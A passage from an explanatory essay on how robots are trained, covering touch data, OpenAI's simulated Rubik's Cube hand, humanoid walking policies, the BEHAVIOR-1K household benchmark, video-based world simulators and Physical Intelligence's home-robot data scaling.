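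Real videos often contain clues, such as drops of water, that a model can learn to use. In *Imagining the Sense of Touch* (2026), a model generated touch readings for policies that had no touch sensor. Over six simulated tasks, the average success rate was 53.6% with vision alone, 57.5% with imagined touch and 58.2% with real touch. Imagined touch was nearly as good as real touch, but real touch added less than five percentage points over vision alone, so there was little gain for imagined touch to recover. A model can also only learn what a touch reading should be if somebody has recorded touch alongside video.

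A company might not need much of that paired data. *SimpleTouch* (2026) describes a policy with no earlier training on touch that learned each task from 50 demonstrations with touch data. Its average success rate was 77.5%, compared with 45.2% for the next best policy of its kind. If this result holds up more widely, a company could use video to teach a robot what to do and in what order, then add touch from a much smaller set of recordings, which would make years of video without touch far more useful. But recording 50 demonstrations for each task would still be a lot of work for a general-purpose robot.

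Recording touch from the start is cheap on a robot, where a pair of pads costs about $70, but it is harder with people. If a sensor glove dulls the wearer's sense of touch, as the rubber thimbles did, the wearer will probably grip harder than usual and the glove will record the wrong forces. Brooks describes an alternative from Pulkit Agrawal's group at MIT, in which a person wears a glove with a robot hand attached about ten centimetres away and handles objects with the robot hand. The robot's own sensors record the touch, though the wearer feels only the forces at the joints.

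A company that records touch still has to choose which kind to record. If its pads measure only pressure, and sideways stretching matters as much as Qin and colleagues' results suggest, its data will still have the same gap.

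## Simulated training of OpenAI's robot hand and of walking robots

A robot that trains in simulation doesn't need recordings of people at work, and its simulator can calculate every contact force, though those forces may be wrong. Even so, in October 2019 the AI company OpenAI got a five-fingered robot hand to solve a Rubik's Cube with a policy trained only in simulation.

*Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019) describes OpenAI's method. Matthias Plappert, who argued in 2026 that humanoids have a harder data problem than robotaxis, was a co-author. Ordinary software worked out which faces to turn. The policy controlled the hand's 20 powered joints, flipping the cube to bring the right face to the top and then rotating that face.

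The policy had no touch readings. Three cameras located the cube, a motion-capture system tracked the fingertips, and in most tests, sensors inside the cube measured the angle of each face. The objects a household robot handles would not contain such sensors.

### Domain randomisation and its automatic widening

Akkaya and colleagues built the simulated cube from 26 rigid pieces and matched its physics only roughly to a real cube's. They relied on domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's settings at random during training. A policy that can handle the whole range of settings should work on the real robot if the real world lies within that range.

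Without randomisation, the network that located the cube in camera images had an orientation error of 4 degrees on simulated images and 129 degrees on real ones. With randomised lighting, colours and camera positions, the errors were 6.5 and 7.8 degrees.

Somebody has to choose the ranges, however. If they are too narrow, they may exclude the real world, and if they are too wide from the start, the policy may never learn the task. OpenAI's answer was an algorithm that widens the ranges as the policy improves:

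1. Training starts in a single simulated world, with settings measured on the real hand. Every setting has a lower and an upper limit, which are equal at first.
2. The algorithm picks one setting and fixes it at one of its limits, such as the heaviest cube allowed so far. It draws the other settings at random from their current ranges.
3. It runs the policy in this world and records how many flips and rotations the policy completes.
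4. Once it has enough results for that limit, it averages them. If the average is above a high threshold, it moves the limit outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, it moves the limit back.
5. It repeats this for other limits, while the policy keeps training on worlds drawn from the current ranges.

By the end of training, the simulated cubes measured 4.9 to 6.6 centimetres across and weighed 36 to 158 grams, and gravity ranged from about 60% to 140% of its real strength. Although the real hand only has to work in normal gravity, a policy that can handle such variety is more likely to tolerate unnoticed errors in the simulator.

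The policy also had a memory, which let it adapt to each world during a run. In simulation, its first flip averaged about 5.6 seconds and later ones about 4. When the researchers erased its memory or changed the physics halfway through, it slowed down and then recovered. After the hand had handled the cube for a few seconds, a simple classifier could predict with over 80% accuracy, from the policy's internal activity, whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

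### What 13,000 years of practice achieved

Training used roughly 13,000 years of simulated experience, accumulated over several months on 64 graphics processors and 920 other computers. Akkaya and colleagues then tested each policy ten times on the real hand. They counted successful flips and rotations, up to 50. The easier scramble needed 15 face rotations and the harder one 26, the most any scramble can require.

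| Training and sensing | Average successful moves | Easier scramble | Harder scramble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-set ranges, two weeks | 1.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, two weeks | 3.8 | 0% | 0% |
| Automatic ranges, months | 26.8 | 60% | 20% |
| The same policy, with cameras instead of sensors in the cube | 12.8 | 20% | 0% |

The best policy had far more training than the one with hand-set ranges, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement came from automatic widening. A simpler task, turning a block to a series of target positions, allows a fairer comparison because both policies trained for the same time. On the real hand, the policy with hand-set ranges reached 2.7 targets in a row, and the policy with automatic ranges reached 13.3. In simulation they had scored 42.5 and 40.5, so the simulated scores didn't predict that the first would do much worse on the real hand.

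The last row of the table also shows how much sensors matter. The same policy completed less than half as many moves when cameras had to estimate the angles of the cube's faces.

### How a humanoid learns to walk

Walking takes far less simulated practice. In *Learning Sim-to-Real Humanoid Locomotion in 15 Minutes*, Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues (2025) at Amazon trained two models of humanoid robot to walk, using one graphics card for each training run.

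The simulator runs thousands of copies of the robot at once. Each copy receives a command, such as walking forwards at a certain speed, and the policy sets a target angle for every joint many times a second. One command in five is to stand still, because a robot trained only to walk may never learn to stop.

The score has fewer than ten parts. The robot gains points for matching the commanded speed and direction, lifting its feet properly and staying up. It loses points for leaning, crossing its feet, adopting extreme postures or moving jerkily. If anything other than a foot touches the ground, the attempt ends.

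In simulation, Seo and colleagues randomised friction, the robot's mass and centre of mass, the response of its joints and the delay before each action. Varying the mass also prepares the robot to carry a payload. They mixed flat and rough ground and pushed the robot every few seconds.

In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the friction coefficient ranged from 0.2, which is slippery, to 1.5, and for walking the motors had between 70% and 100% of their normal strength. *Humanoid SRL* (2026) describes delaying actions by up to 20 milliseconds.

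A real-world test suggests that varying friction in simulation helps. In *Towards Reinforcement Learning for Space Robotics* (2026), a walking policy trained with friction coefficients between 0.6 and 1.0 produced a more stable walk on a slippery real floor than one trained with a coefficient of exactly 1.0.

The policy usually needs no further training on the real robot. If the robot behaves badly, engineers look for something the simulator has left out, add it and train again. They therefore still need real-world experience to correct the simulator, but not thousands of hours of it.

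### A 14-second sprint and 140 years of football

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) report in *Push the Limit* that a 1.8-metre humanoid from Noetix Robotics ran 100 metres in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. Its policy trained for about 15 hours on 32,768 simulated copies of the robot. The only human recordings were 268 seconds of motion capture, which helped the robot move naturally.

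The robot ran without using cameras. It had sensors for the position and speed of its joints, and a motion sensor in its torso. These are enough on a running track, but Huang and colleagues note that on stairs or broken ground the robot would need to sense what is ahead.

The robot also had little strength in reserve at top speed, when its hips and knees used about 99% of the available torque. In simulation, it recovered from every push at 5.5 metres per second, but at 6.5 it recovered from only 56% of backward pushes and 72% of sideways ones.

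In *Physical Self-Play* (2026), the robotics company Skild AI describes training a policy to play football against recent versions of itself, with scoring as its only objective. Its opponents therefore improved as it did. The policy learned to get up after a fall, dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle. After 140 years of simulated play, Skild loaded it onto a real Unitree G1 humanoid, which can play against people and other robots.

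Scoring was the only objective in the self-play stage, but not in earlier training. Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026) explains that Skild started with S1, its general-purpose robot model, and first gave it dribbling and kicking drills, each with its own score and a human example to follow. This head start makes it misleading to compare Skild's 140 years with OpenAI's 13,000. Skild has shown videos of the robot playing but has not yet explained in detail how it transferred the policy, so it is hard to judge how reliably the robot plays.

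### Why random sampling can cover a floor

Walking suits simulation because engineers know the robot's body well and need only a few numbers to describe the ground. Yunzhu Li, a roboticist at Columbia University, told Robotics & Automation News that a company knows the geometry, joints, motors and sensors of a robot it has built. A robot that kicks a rock while walking only has to stay upright, but one whose job is to move the rock has to control where the rock goes and how it turns. Li's admission of simulation's limits is more credible because Li co-founded a company that sells robot simulations.

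Random sampling can cover a small number of settings well, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose there are eight settings, including friction, payload, motor strength and delay, and each can be low, medium or high. That makes 3⁸ = 6,561 combinations. If 4,096 simulated robots make ten attempts each and draw new settings every time, each combination will come up about six times on average. Attempts last at most 20 seconds in Seo and colleagues' setup, so ten attempts take at most 200 seconds of simulated time.

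Friction is also forgiving for a foot. In the standard model, a foot pressing down with force N will not slip as long as the sideways force on it, T, satisfies

T ≤ μN

where μ is again the coefficient of friction. If a robot's feet never push sideways with more than 0.3 times the downward force, they will stick whether μ is 0.4 or 1.2, and the robot will move in the same way. The simulator doesn't need the exact value. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026), a survey, cites a comparison of physics engines that is consistent with this. On flat ground, the choice of contact model hardly affected how a four-legged robot moved. The engines' results differed only on rough, slippery ground.

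OpenAI's hand had to manipulate only one known object, so the researchers could model all 26 pieces of the cube and then vary its size, weight and friction. Skild's robot likewise had only one ball to deal with. A general-purpose robot will have to handle objects of many different shapes, and researchers can't cover differences like that between a mug and a bunch of keys by gradually increasing a single setting.

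### Why contact is hard to simulate

Hands often work much closer to the point of slipping than feet do. Suppose a fingertip presses on a sliding lid with 4 newtons and needs 1.9 newtons to drag it open. If the coefficient of friction, μ, is 0.5, the finger can pull with up to 2 newtons before it slips, so the lid opens. If μ is really 0.45, only 10% lower, the limit is 1.8 newtons and the finger slides across the lid without opening it.

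The robot can press harder to leave a margin against slipping, unless the object is fragile. But some tasks require slipping. To turn a match the right way round, for example, a hand may let it slide against one finger while another holds it still. A simulator then has to calculate accurately when the match will slip.

Touch sensors are also hard to simulate. *TactileLab* (2026) describes a simulator for soft touch pads that assumes the pad sticks to the object. The real sensor can detect slip, but how to include slip in the simulation is still an open problem.

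Small errors in shape matter too. When OpenAI's researchers gave the pieces of their simulated cube perfectly sharp edges, a face would turn only if the others were almost exactly aligned. Cutting 1.4 millimetres off the edges made the cube behave much more like a real one.

Many simulators save computation by replacing an object's true shape with a simpler one when they check for contact. If they wrap a mug in the smallest shape with no hollows, the hole in its handle is filled in.

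According to *Real-IKEA* (2026), coarse simulators also seal off the space behind a furniture handle, so a robot can't learn to hook its fingers through. It learns to pinch the handle instead, and its grip slips when a real drawer resists.

Simulators also introduce errors because they advance time in small steps. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* explains that in some physics engines an approaching object can overlap a surface by roughly its speed multiplied by the length of a step. At 200 steps a second, a fingertip moving at 10 centimetres a second could sink half a millimetre into a solid object. That hardly matters for a foot on a floor, but it could affect whether a plug fits its socket.

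Soft materials are even harder to simulate, and *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026) notes that simulators mostly treat objects as rigid. *HermiteTwin* (2026) reports that when researchers tried to lift a simulated cloth by friction alone, the cloth often slipped out of the gripper or the calculation stalled. The simulation also took at least three times as long as when they attached the cloth to the gripper.

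Such shortcuts can be good enough. *SimWeaver* (2026) stopped the simulator from checking whether the cloth touched itself near the gripper's jaws, and found no measurable loss when transferring its policies to real cloth. But a cloth attached to the gripper can never slip, so a policy trained only on attached cloth gets no practice at recovering from a slip.

### Mixing simulated and real demonstrations

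Companies don't have to choose between simulated and real data. Maddukuri, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Sim-and-Real Co-Training*, trained policies to imitate both kinds of demonstration at once, minimising

L = αL(sim) + (1 − α)L(real)

where each L on the right is the average error in copying the actions in one dataset, and α sets the weight of the simulated data. The weighting matters because simulated demonstrations usually far outnumber real ones. With 1,500 simulated and 100 real demonstrations of equal length, simply pooling them would give the real ones only 6% of the weight. Setting α to 0.5 gives them half.

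The simulated demonstrations start with people too. Software cuts a few dozen human demonstrations into segments, shifts each segment to fit new object positions, and rejoins them. On a robot arm and a humanoid, adding simulated data improved real-world performance by an average of 38%, even though the simulations differed noticeably from the real scenes.

In *Getting Out and Getting Back*, Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026) measured how much simulation accuracy matters. Their robot hand picked objects off a moving conveyor belt and sorted them by colour. Trained on 100 real demonstrations, it succeeded in 52% of 50 real attempts. Adding about 1,500 demonstrations from a carefully matched simulator raised this to 86%, a difference unlikely to be due to chance.

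To match the simulator to reality, the researchers calibrated the cameras, weighed the objects and fitted the simulated arm to recordings of the real one. They also made the simulated motions resemble human ones. With neither change, the success rate was only 58%. On average, a more accurate simulation added 18 percentage points and more human-like motions 10, though these smaller differences are less certain.

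The robot seems to have learned from the simulated data how to recover after missing an object. In one attempt, it missed an object, then moved quickly back along the belt and caught it. The real data contained few examples of such a recovery because the researchers had discarded failed human attempts.

They also tried the method on a model that Industrial Next, the company where they did the work, had already trained on other data. With 100 real demonstrations and the simulated ones, the model succeeded at this task 90% of the time, at least as often as with 1,000 real demonstrations alone.

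Mixing real and simulated data doesn't always help this much. In *Zero-HLM* (2026), humanoid policies trained on 100 real and 800 simulated demonstrations succeeded in 32 of 60 attempts across three tasks. On the one task with a direct comparison, the policy trained on the mixture did worse than one trained on 800 simulated demonstrations alone, possibly because the real and simulated images looked too different. In *RoboMIND 2.0* (2025), adding simulated data helped one model with two difficult tasks, but another model never succeeded at either task with any mixture tested.

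These results suggest that a company recording demonstrations should also measure its cameras, its motors and the weight of each object, because those measurements can make thousands of simulated demonstrations more useful. But someone still has to model the objects for the simulation. Although Liu and colleagues' tests included objects that were missing from the real demonstrations, all of them had appeared in the simulation.

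## Simulated homes: the BEHAVIOR-1K benchmark and generated video worlds

In a conventional simulator, somebody has to model every object the robot practises with. Critics of simulation often argue that this can't work for household robots because the situations in a home are unlimited. BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulation of 1,000 everyday activities that a Stanford-led team built, is a good test of that claim.

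### How researchers chose and built 1,000 activities

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) began *BEHAVIOR-1K* by asking people what they wanted robots to do for them. They took about 2,000 activities from surveys of how people spend their time and from WikiHow, a website of practical guides. Then 1,461 people rated the activities on a ten-point scale, with 50 ratings for each. Tedious jobs such as scrubbing the bathroom floor scored highest, and playing games scored lowest. The benchmark contains the 909 highest-scoring activities and 91 from an earlier version.

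The team then assembled 50 places, including houses, gardens, offices, restaurants and shops, with 373 rooms in total. It filled them from a library of 9,318 object models in 1,949 categories, and gave each model physical properties such as mass and friction. Each activity involves 3 to 47 objects.

Each activity has a start and a goal, written as logical statements. For example, the food may start frozen and need to end up cooked and on a plate. The goal doesn't specify where on the plate, so many final arrangements count as success.

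The simulator, OmniGibson, runs on NVIDIA's physics software. It records an object's position and whether the object is hot, soaked, dirty, sliced or folded. More than half of the activities are impossible to simulate without liquids, cloth and other soft materials.

Many of these states follow simple rules instead of detailed physics. An object warms up when it is next to a heat source that is on, and dough turns into a pie when it reaches a certain temperature in the oven. A robot can learn from these rules to put the dough in a hot oven and wait, but probably not how dough sticks to its fingers.

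Li and colleagues also left out every activity that requires interaction with people, because realistic people are hard to simulate, although a household robot will have to share a home with them.

In an early test, the team trained a policy to collect rubbish in a simulated copy of a mock apartment by choosing from ready-made actions, such as picking something up. The policy succeeded in about 40% of 50 simulated attempts but in none of 26 attempts on a real robot. When a person chose the actions, the real robot still succeeded only 22% of the time. Differences between simulated and real images led to mistakes by the policy, and grasping caused about 40% of the real failures.

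The simulator made grasping too easy. During training, an object became rigidly attached to the gripper once all the fingers touched it. When the researchers switched to realistic grasping in simulation, success rates on three activities, which had ranged from 36% to 73%, fell to zero.

### The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge

Policies have improved a lot since then, at least in the simulator. The 2026 BEHAVIOR Challenge, an annual competition, set 100 full-length household tasks in seven simulated scenes. The robot has a wheeled base, a jointed torso and two arms with simple grippers. Its policy receives colour images, depth measurements and the state of the robot's body, but no touch readings.

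The organisers supplied 200 demonstrations of each task, which people recorded by teleoperating the simulated robot. The 20,000 demonstrations total 1,950 hours, about a year of full-time work for one person. Simulating the tasks avoided the cost of robots and broken household items, but people still had to demonstrate them.

A typical demonstration lasts nearly six minutes, and the policy must finish within 1.5 times the average human time. Each attempt scores the fraction of goal conditions it meets, and the average over all attempts is the Q-score. According to the rules of the BEHAVIOR Challenge (2026), the organisers ranked the top entries by running them on arrangements that the teams had not seen.

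*WAM is capable in BEHAVIOR-1K* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2026) describes the runner-up and gives the official results. The 2025 figures come from the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*.

| Hidden-test results | Tasks | Q-score | Tasks fully completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 winner | 50 | 0.260 | 12.4% |
| 2026 runner-up | 100 | 0.615 | 41.2% |
| 2026 winner | 100 | 0.683 | 48.2% |

The 2026 winner was The North Star, a Huawei team that had finished fourth the year before with 7.6% of tasks completed. 网易's *踢开具身Scaling的另一扇门* (2026) identifies it as Huawei's Noah team. Judging by the team's scores, even its failed attempts met nearly 40% of the goal conditions on average.

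The two years aren't directly comparable, since half the tasks were new and the time limit was tighter. The 2025 winners provide a better comparison because they entered again with an improved version of the same model, finishing ninth. Their paper, *One Policy for 100 Household Tasks* (Larchenko, Zarin and colleagues, 2026), reports that their score on the original 50 tasks rose from 0.260 to 0.371, mostly from more and better training.

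The challenge has no sim-to-real gap, because policies are trained and tested in the same simulator, yet the best one fails more than half the time. These results suggest that a lack of simulated variety isn't the main thing holding household robots back today. Another 10,000 simulated kitchens would do little to improve the best policy if it can't yet handle the seven scenes it has.

Reliability seems to be a large part of the problem. The system in *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) completed 88 of the 100 tasks at least once in the public test, but only 45.4% of its attempts succeeded.

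Its Q-score also fell from 0.641 on the public arrangements to 0.498 on the hidden ones. The system may have been tuned too closely to the public arrangements, but time limits or connection problems in the official test could also explain the fall. The runner-up's score barely changed, so new arrangements don't always cause a large drop. Still, the new arrangements can differ a lot from the training data. In one task, Larchenko and colleagues found a tray of bacon 41 centimetres lower than in any of the 199 training demonstrations.

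General-purpose language models offer another way to handle unfamiliar arrangements. Larchenko and colleagues let OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra control the robot in 14 tasks, using software tools for looking and moving. Its average score was 0.639, compared with 0.108 for their trained policy. They had picked those tasks because Astra did better on them in trials, so the comparison favors Astra. But *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) reports that an Astra system attempted all 100 tasks once each and completed 37. It also reports that the system used more than 70 million tokens and 400 minutes per task, including preparation.

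Such models could also replace some human demonstrations if they are accurate enough for robots to practise in. In *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026), groups of AI agents practised six of the 2025 tasks in parallel simulations. They had pictures of a successful attempt but no recording of the robot's actions. After 128 practice attempts per task, they reached an average score of 46.5% on tasks where earlier entries had made little progress.

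### Counting the contacts in a kitchen

The argument that homes are unbounded gets much of its force from how quickly combinations multiply. Suppose a kitchen contains 20 movable objects. The number of pairs that could touch is

20 × 19 / 2 = 190

Each pair has its own friction and fit. A lid may sit firmly on one pan, slide around on another and fall into a third. If each object can be dry, wet or greasy, the 190 pairs become 1,710 cases. There are also 1,140 possible groups of three, such as a spoon caught between a pan and its lid. Replacing an object with one of a different shape or material adds more cases.

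However, developers don't have to build the 190 pairs separately. A physics engine works out whether a lid fits a pan from the two shapes, and usually estimates the friction between them by combining a value for each object. The developers therefore need 20 good models, and adding a 21st object takes only one more model even though it creates 20 new pairs.

BEHAVIOR-1K's 9,318 models form about 43 million pairs in this way. Checking each pair for one minute would take one person about 360 working years. Combining two friction values is only an approximation, because real friction depends on how the two surfaces interact. The simulator can produce a contact between any two objects in the library, but nobody knows how many of those contacts are realistic.

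A junction with 20 road users also has 190 pairs that could touch. Unlike a driving simulator, though, a kitchen simulator has to keep running after the first contact.

### Infinite, or too large to build by hand

Strictly speaking, kitchens and roads both present infinitely many situations, because a mug can stand at any point on a worktop and another car can cut in at any distance. Simulation is still useful for robotaxis, so an infinite number of situations doesn't by itself make it useless for household robots.

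OmniGibson can easily generate an unlimited number of starting arrangements for each activity by moving objects around and swapping one model for another. But these arrangements can still leave out most of what matters, because they only use objects already in the simulator's library. A jar with an unusual catch, for example, will never appear unless somebody adds one.

So the argument must instead be that homes contain too much behaviour-relevant variety for people to build by hand in simulation, and that policies trained on the part they have built don't generalise well enough to the rest. A robot doesn't need to practise with every mug if it can learn about handles from a few hundred of them.

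BEHAVIOR-1K provides some support for the claim about building by hand. Most of its objects appear in only a few activities, so a team that adds new activities will probably have to keep adding objects too. The benchmark has only 50 places, while a company selling household robots would need them to work in millions.

The benchmark provides less evidence about generalisation, because its hidden test changes the arrangement of tasks the policies were trained on but includes no new kinds of chore.

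AI may also reduce the need to build simulated homes by hand. Jiang (2026), in *Chinese researchers tackle AI training bottleneck for household robots*, reports on Kairos-HomeWorld, a system that generates whole simulated homes, whereas earlier generators mostly produced single rooms. This could make layouts easier to produce, but the objects in them would still need realistic weights, surfaces and moving parts.

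### Simulators that learn from video

A more radical approach is to build no objects at all and instead use a learned simulator, a neural network that predicts what the robot's cameras will show after each action. It can generate a towel without anyone specifying the towel's shape or how its fabric bends.

Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics team built one from Veo 2, a model that generates video from text, as *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (2025) describes. The process goes roughly as follows:

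1. Engineers start with a model trained on a huge collection of ordinary video, which contains many examples of things falling, folding and spilling.
2. They collect robot recordings that pair the camera images with the position of the robot's arms at each moment.
3. They give the model an image and the arm positions that came next, and train it to predict the images that followed.
4. To test a policy, they give it a starting image and an instruction. The policy chooses its next movements, the model generates the resulting images, and the policy uses those images to choose again.
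5. A person watches the finished video and marks it as a success or a failure.

Engineers can also train a policy in the same loop, using the marks as rewards for reinforcement learning and generated videos of successful attempts as extra demonstrations. Training is riskier than testing because a policy that practises for long enough may learn to exploit the model's mistakes.

The team tested eight versions of a policy for a two-armed tabletop robot on five tasks, such as putting a snack bar into a lunch bag. The model generated matching views for all four of the robot's cameras. Across 80 combinations of scene and instruction, its predicted success rates rose and fell with the real ones and ranked the eight versions accurately. But the predicted rates were too low, so the simulator is better for comparing policies than for estimating how often they will fail.

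### Testing scenes that nobody has built

The more important test for this argument used scenes outside the training data. The researchers edited the starting picture to add a coloured cloth background, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or an unfamiliar object that the robot had to handle. They then reproduced the edited scenes with real objects, as part of the study's more than 1,600 real trials.

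For the best policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the soft toys would hurt its performance the least and the unfamiliar objects the most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, but it is based on only four kinds of change. Four pairs of unrelated numbers would correlate at least that strongly about 7% of the time.

The team also measured ranking errors. For each kind of change, they found the others that the simulator had ranked in the wrong order relative to it, and took the largest real difference in success rate. These differences averaged 0.06, or six percentage points, so the conditions it misordered tended to have similar real success rates.

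Comparisons between five versions of the policy also showed strong correlations, especially for new backgrounds and soft toys. Unfamiliar objects were harder to assess because every version handled them badly. The evidence is therefore weakest for unfamiliar objects, the kind of variety that matters most for a household robot.

The simulator also revealed mistakes of understanding. In one generated scene, the robot was told to put a pink brush in a bowl but reached for a more familiar banana. In another, it touched a person's hand while rushing to pick up a red block. It also closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. The researchers found the same unsafe behaviour when they recreated the hand and laptop scenes with real props.

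These scenes are rare cases, like Waymo's closed lanes. An image editor can produce thousands of them without endangering anyone's hand. On this evidence, learned simulators are a strong reason to doubt the claim that nobody can build enough scenes, at least for mistakes visible in a picture.

### From world models to policies

Other companies have built similar simulators. The Veo study mentions NVIDIA's Cosmos-Predict2, which receives the robot's actions directly, and a model from the humanoid company 1X that uses latent actions, compressed codes for movement learned by a network. 1X titled its 2025 report on the model *Evaluating Bits, Not Atoms* because the purpose was to test policies without running a robot.

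NVIDIA's newer Cosmos 3 can generate actions as well as video. He et al. used it to build their runner-up entry in the BEHAVIOR Challenge. Their policy learns to predict the next images and actions together from the same human demonstrations, rather than practising inside generated video.

Learning to predict images may help a policy even if it doesn't generate them while the robot is working. He and colleagues cite experiments with another system, Fast-WAM, in which removing video prediction from training hurt performance more than skipping it during operation. Their comparisons don't isolate how much video prediction contributed to their second place, and the winner's higher score shows that many other choices matter.

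### Drifting objects and missing forces

Google introduced Genie 4, its latest general-purpose world model, on 27 October 2026. *Google introduces cutting-edge Genie 4 world model* (Deutscher, 2026) explains that users describe a world in words, move around in it and change it as they go. Google is also testing it for robotics. The language model Gemini 4 Argon expands a short request, such as a robot arm soldering two car parts together, into dozens of detailed prompts, and Genie 4 turns them into footage that could help train a robot.

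Google acknowledges that objects and visual details can drift during longer sessions, according to *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026). Viewers of the launch videos noticed a castle tower change from square to round and a helmet appear on a motorcyclist. Google also lists complex interactions and spatial accuracy among unsolved problems, and has not published a benchmark comparing the model's physics with real measurements.

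Drift is a serious problem for chores. If a robot puts six plates in a cupboard and closes the door, a physics simulator stores where the plates are. A video model has to generate them again when the door opens, and may produce five. The robot could then fail a task it had done correctly, or learn that putting things away makes them disappear. Drift matters less for driving because a car rarely has to return to objects it left out of sight. This helps explain why the Waymo World Model can be useful although it comes from an earlier version of Genie.

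The Veo simulator generated only eight seconds at a time, which avoided most of the problem. An average BEHAVIOR demonstration is about 44 times as long. If each eight-second stretch had a 95% chance of containing no serious error, and the errors were independent, only about 10% of full-length runs would be free of serious errors. For 90% of runs to be free of them, no more than about one stretch in 420 could contain a serious error.

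Contact causes errors even in short videos. The Veo researchers found that interactions with small objects were still difficult to simulate, and in one example a new object appeared while the gripper was handling something else. Conventional simulators also get contact wrong, as OpenAI found with the Rubik's Cube. Engineers can find and correct the friction value or shape that caused the error in a conventional simulator, but a video model has no such settings to adjust.

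The Veo simulator takes in images and arm positions and produces only images. It doesn't calculate how hard the gripper is squeezing or what touch sensors in its fingertips would measure, so a policy can't learn there to adjust its grip in response to touch.

A robot company could overcome this limit by training a simulator to generate touch readings, as Waymo did with lidar. Waymo already had a large archive of camera and lidar recordings from the same drives, but a robot company would first have to record video, actions and touch together.

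Learned simulators therefore reduce the work of building scenes but make detailed robot recordings more valuable. Failed attempts are especially useful, because a model trained only on successful grasps has little basis for predicting what happens when a mug slips. He and colleagues describe how Cosmos Policy, another Cosmos model, improves its world model with recordings of the policy's own attempts. A company that deletes its robots' failures to keep its demonstrations clean may be discarding the recordings that would most improve its simulator.

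## Physical Intelligence's robots in homes they had not seen

Companies have mostly relied on teleoperation to record real robots doing chores. Physical Intelligence, which Levine co-founded, has used these recordings to train robots that tidy kitchens and bedrooms they have never been in. Its studies are some of the best public evidence on how many homes the training data has to cover before a robot can work in a new one.

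### How people record demonstrations

The operator moves a set of controls and the robot's arms follow, while a computer records the joint positions and camera images. The model learns from each recorded moment to predict the robot's next movements. Most of Physical Intelligence's robots take 50 commands a second, so an hour of work contains 180,000 moments to learn from, though neighbouring ones are almost identical.

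In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) explains that the main advantage of this method is that every recorded movement is one the robot can make. The main drawback is that each hour of data takes an hour of a robot's time and an hour of a person's. The work also takes practice. The expert operators in one of Physical Intelligence's tests had an average of 375 hours' experience.

Operators often can't feel what the robot is touching, which makes them clumsy at delicate jobs. Potter understands that, partly for this reason, only a fraction of teleoperated data is useful for training. A policy that copies everything will also copy the fumbles and hesitations. Physical Intelligence therefore kept only successful recordings below a certain length for the final stage of training its 2025 model, π0.5.

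### Four hundred hours in a hundred homes

*π0.5* (Black, Brown and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company trained this model. Operators recorded about 400 hours of wheeled robots doing chores in about 100 homes, or roughly four hours per home. One person working full time could record that much in about ten weeks, not counting the time needed to move and set up the robots. Waymo's scaling study used more than 1,000 times as many hours.

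The 400 hours supplied only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training. The rest came from other sources:

- robot arms fixed to a surface or stand, which are light enough to carry into a wider range of homes
- many kinds of robot in laboratories, doing jobs from folding shirts to grinding coffee beans
- pictures from the web, with captions, questions and answers, or the locations of objects
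- written labels that break a chore into steps, such as "pick up the pillow"

In the second phase, the researchers added sessions in which an expert gave a partly trained robot spoken-style instructions, one step at a time, and the robot carried out each step. These sessions taught the model to choose sensible steps. They made up only about 11% of the examples used to teach this skill on the wheeled robots, but the robot did significantly worse without them.

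The finished model divides the work in the same way. Given the command "clean the bedroom", it first generates the next step as text and then computes the arm movements for that step. It receives camera images and the state of the robot's body, but no touch readings.

Black and colleagues tested Physical Intelligence's robots in three real homes that were not in the training data. The robots put items in a drawer, laundry in a basket and dishes in a sink, with ten attempts at each task. They did consistently well, but the score gave partial credit, so a robot that put away half the dishes got about 50%. The robots couldn't manage the unfamiliar handles on some drawers. Sometimes a robot's arm blocked its view of the spill it was supposed to wipe, or a robot opened and closed a drawer several times while putting things away.

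### What another home adds

In *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, Lin, Hu and colleagues (2024) had earlier measured the value of variety for one task at a time. They had people use hand-held grippers to pour water from a bottle and to place a computer mouse on its mat. They recorded each task in 32 places, with a different bottle or mouse in each, and tested policies trained on the recordings in eight new places with new objects.

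Adding places and objects kept improving the policies, but repeating the task in the same place stopped helping after about 50 demonstrations. Recording several objects in each place made little difference once there were 16 places. To test this approach, four people spent an afternoon recording demonstrations of two new tasks in 32 places. The resulting policies folded towels successfully in 87.5% of attempts and unplugged chargers in 90%, again in places where no data had been recorded.

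If S is the policy's score, with a maximum of 1, and X is the number of places, each with its own object, the results roughly fit a power law:

1 − S = βX^α

where β and α are constants and α is negative. For the mouse task, Lin and colleagues predict that a score of 0.99 would take 1,191 places. Their policy scored about 0.93 with 32. Reducing the shortfall from 0.07 to 0.01 would therefore take 37 times as many places, and each halving would take almost four times as many. At 50 demonstrations per place, that makes about 60,000 demonstrations of how to put down a mouse.

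This prediction goes far beyond the data. The researchers fitted the curve to six points and assumed that enough variety would remove every error. But it suggests that getting a robot to work fairly well in a new place is much easier than making it reliable there.

Black and colleagues asked a similar question about a model that could do many tasks. They trained versions on wheeled-robot data from 3, 12, 22, 53, 82 and 104 locations. Each version saw the same number of distinct examples, so only the variety of locations changed. Average performance on four chores in mock homes generally rose with the number of locations. The version trained on 104 locations did about as well as one trained on data from the test homes.

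This is good evidence against the strongest claims about the endless variety of homes. For these four chores, training in about 100 homes seems to have been enough that practising in the test home added little. However, both versions still made mistakes, so matching the one that practised in the test home doesn't make a robot reliable.

The result also depended on the other data. A model trained only on the wheeled robots' recordings did much worse, even when those recordings came from the test homes. Leaving out data from either the fixed arms or the laboratory robots also hurt performance. Leaving out the web pictures made no clear difference to performance on the four chores, but the robot became worse at picking out kinds of object it had never handled.

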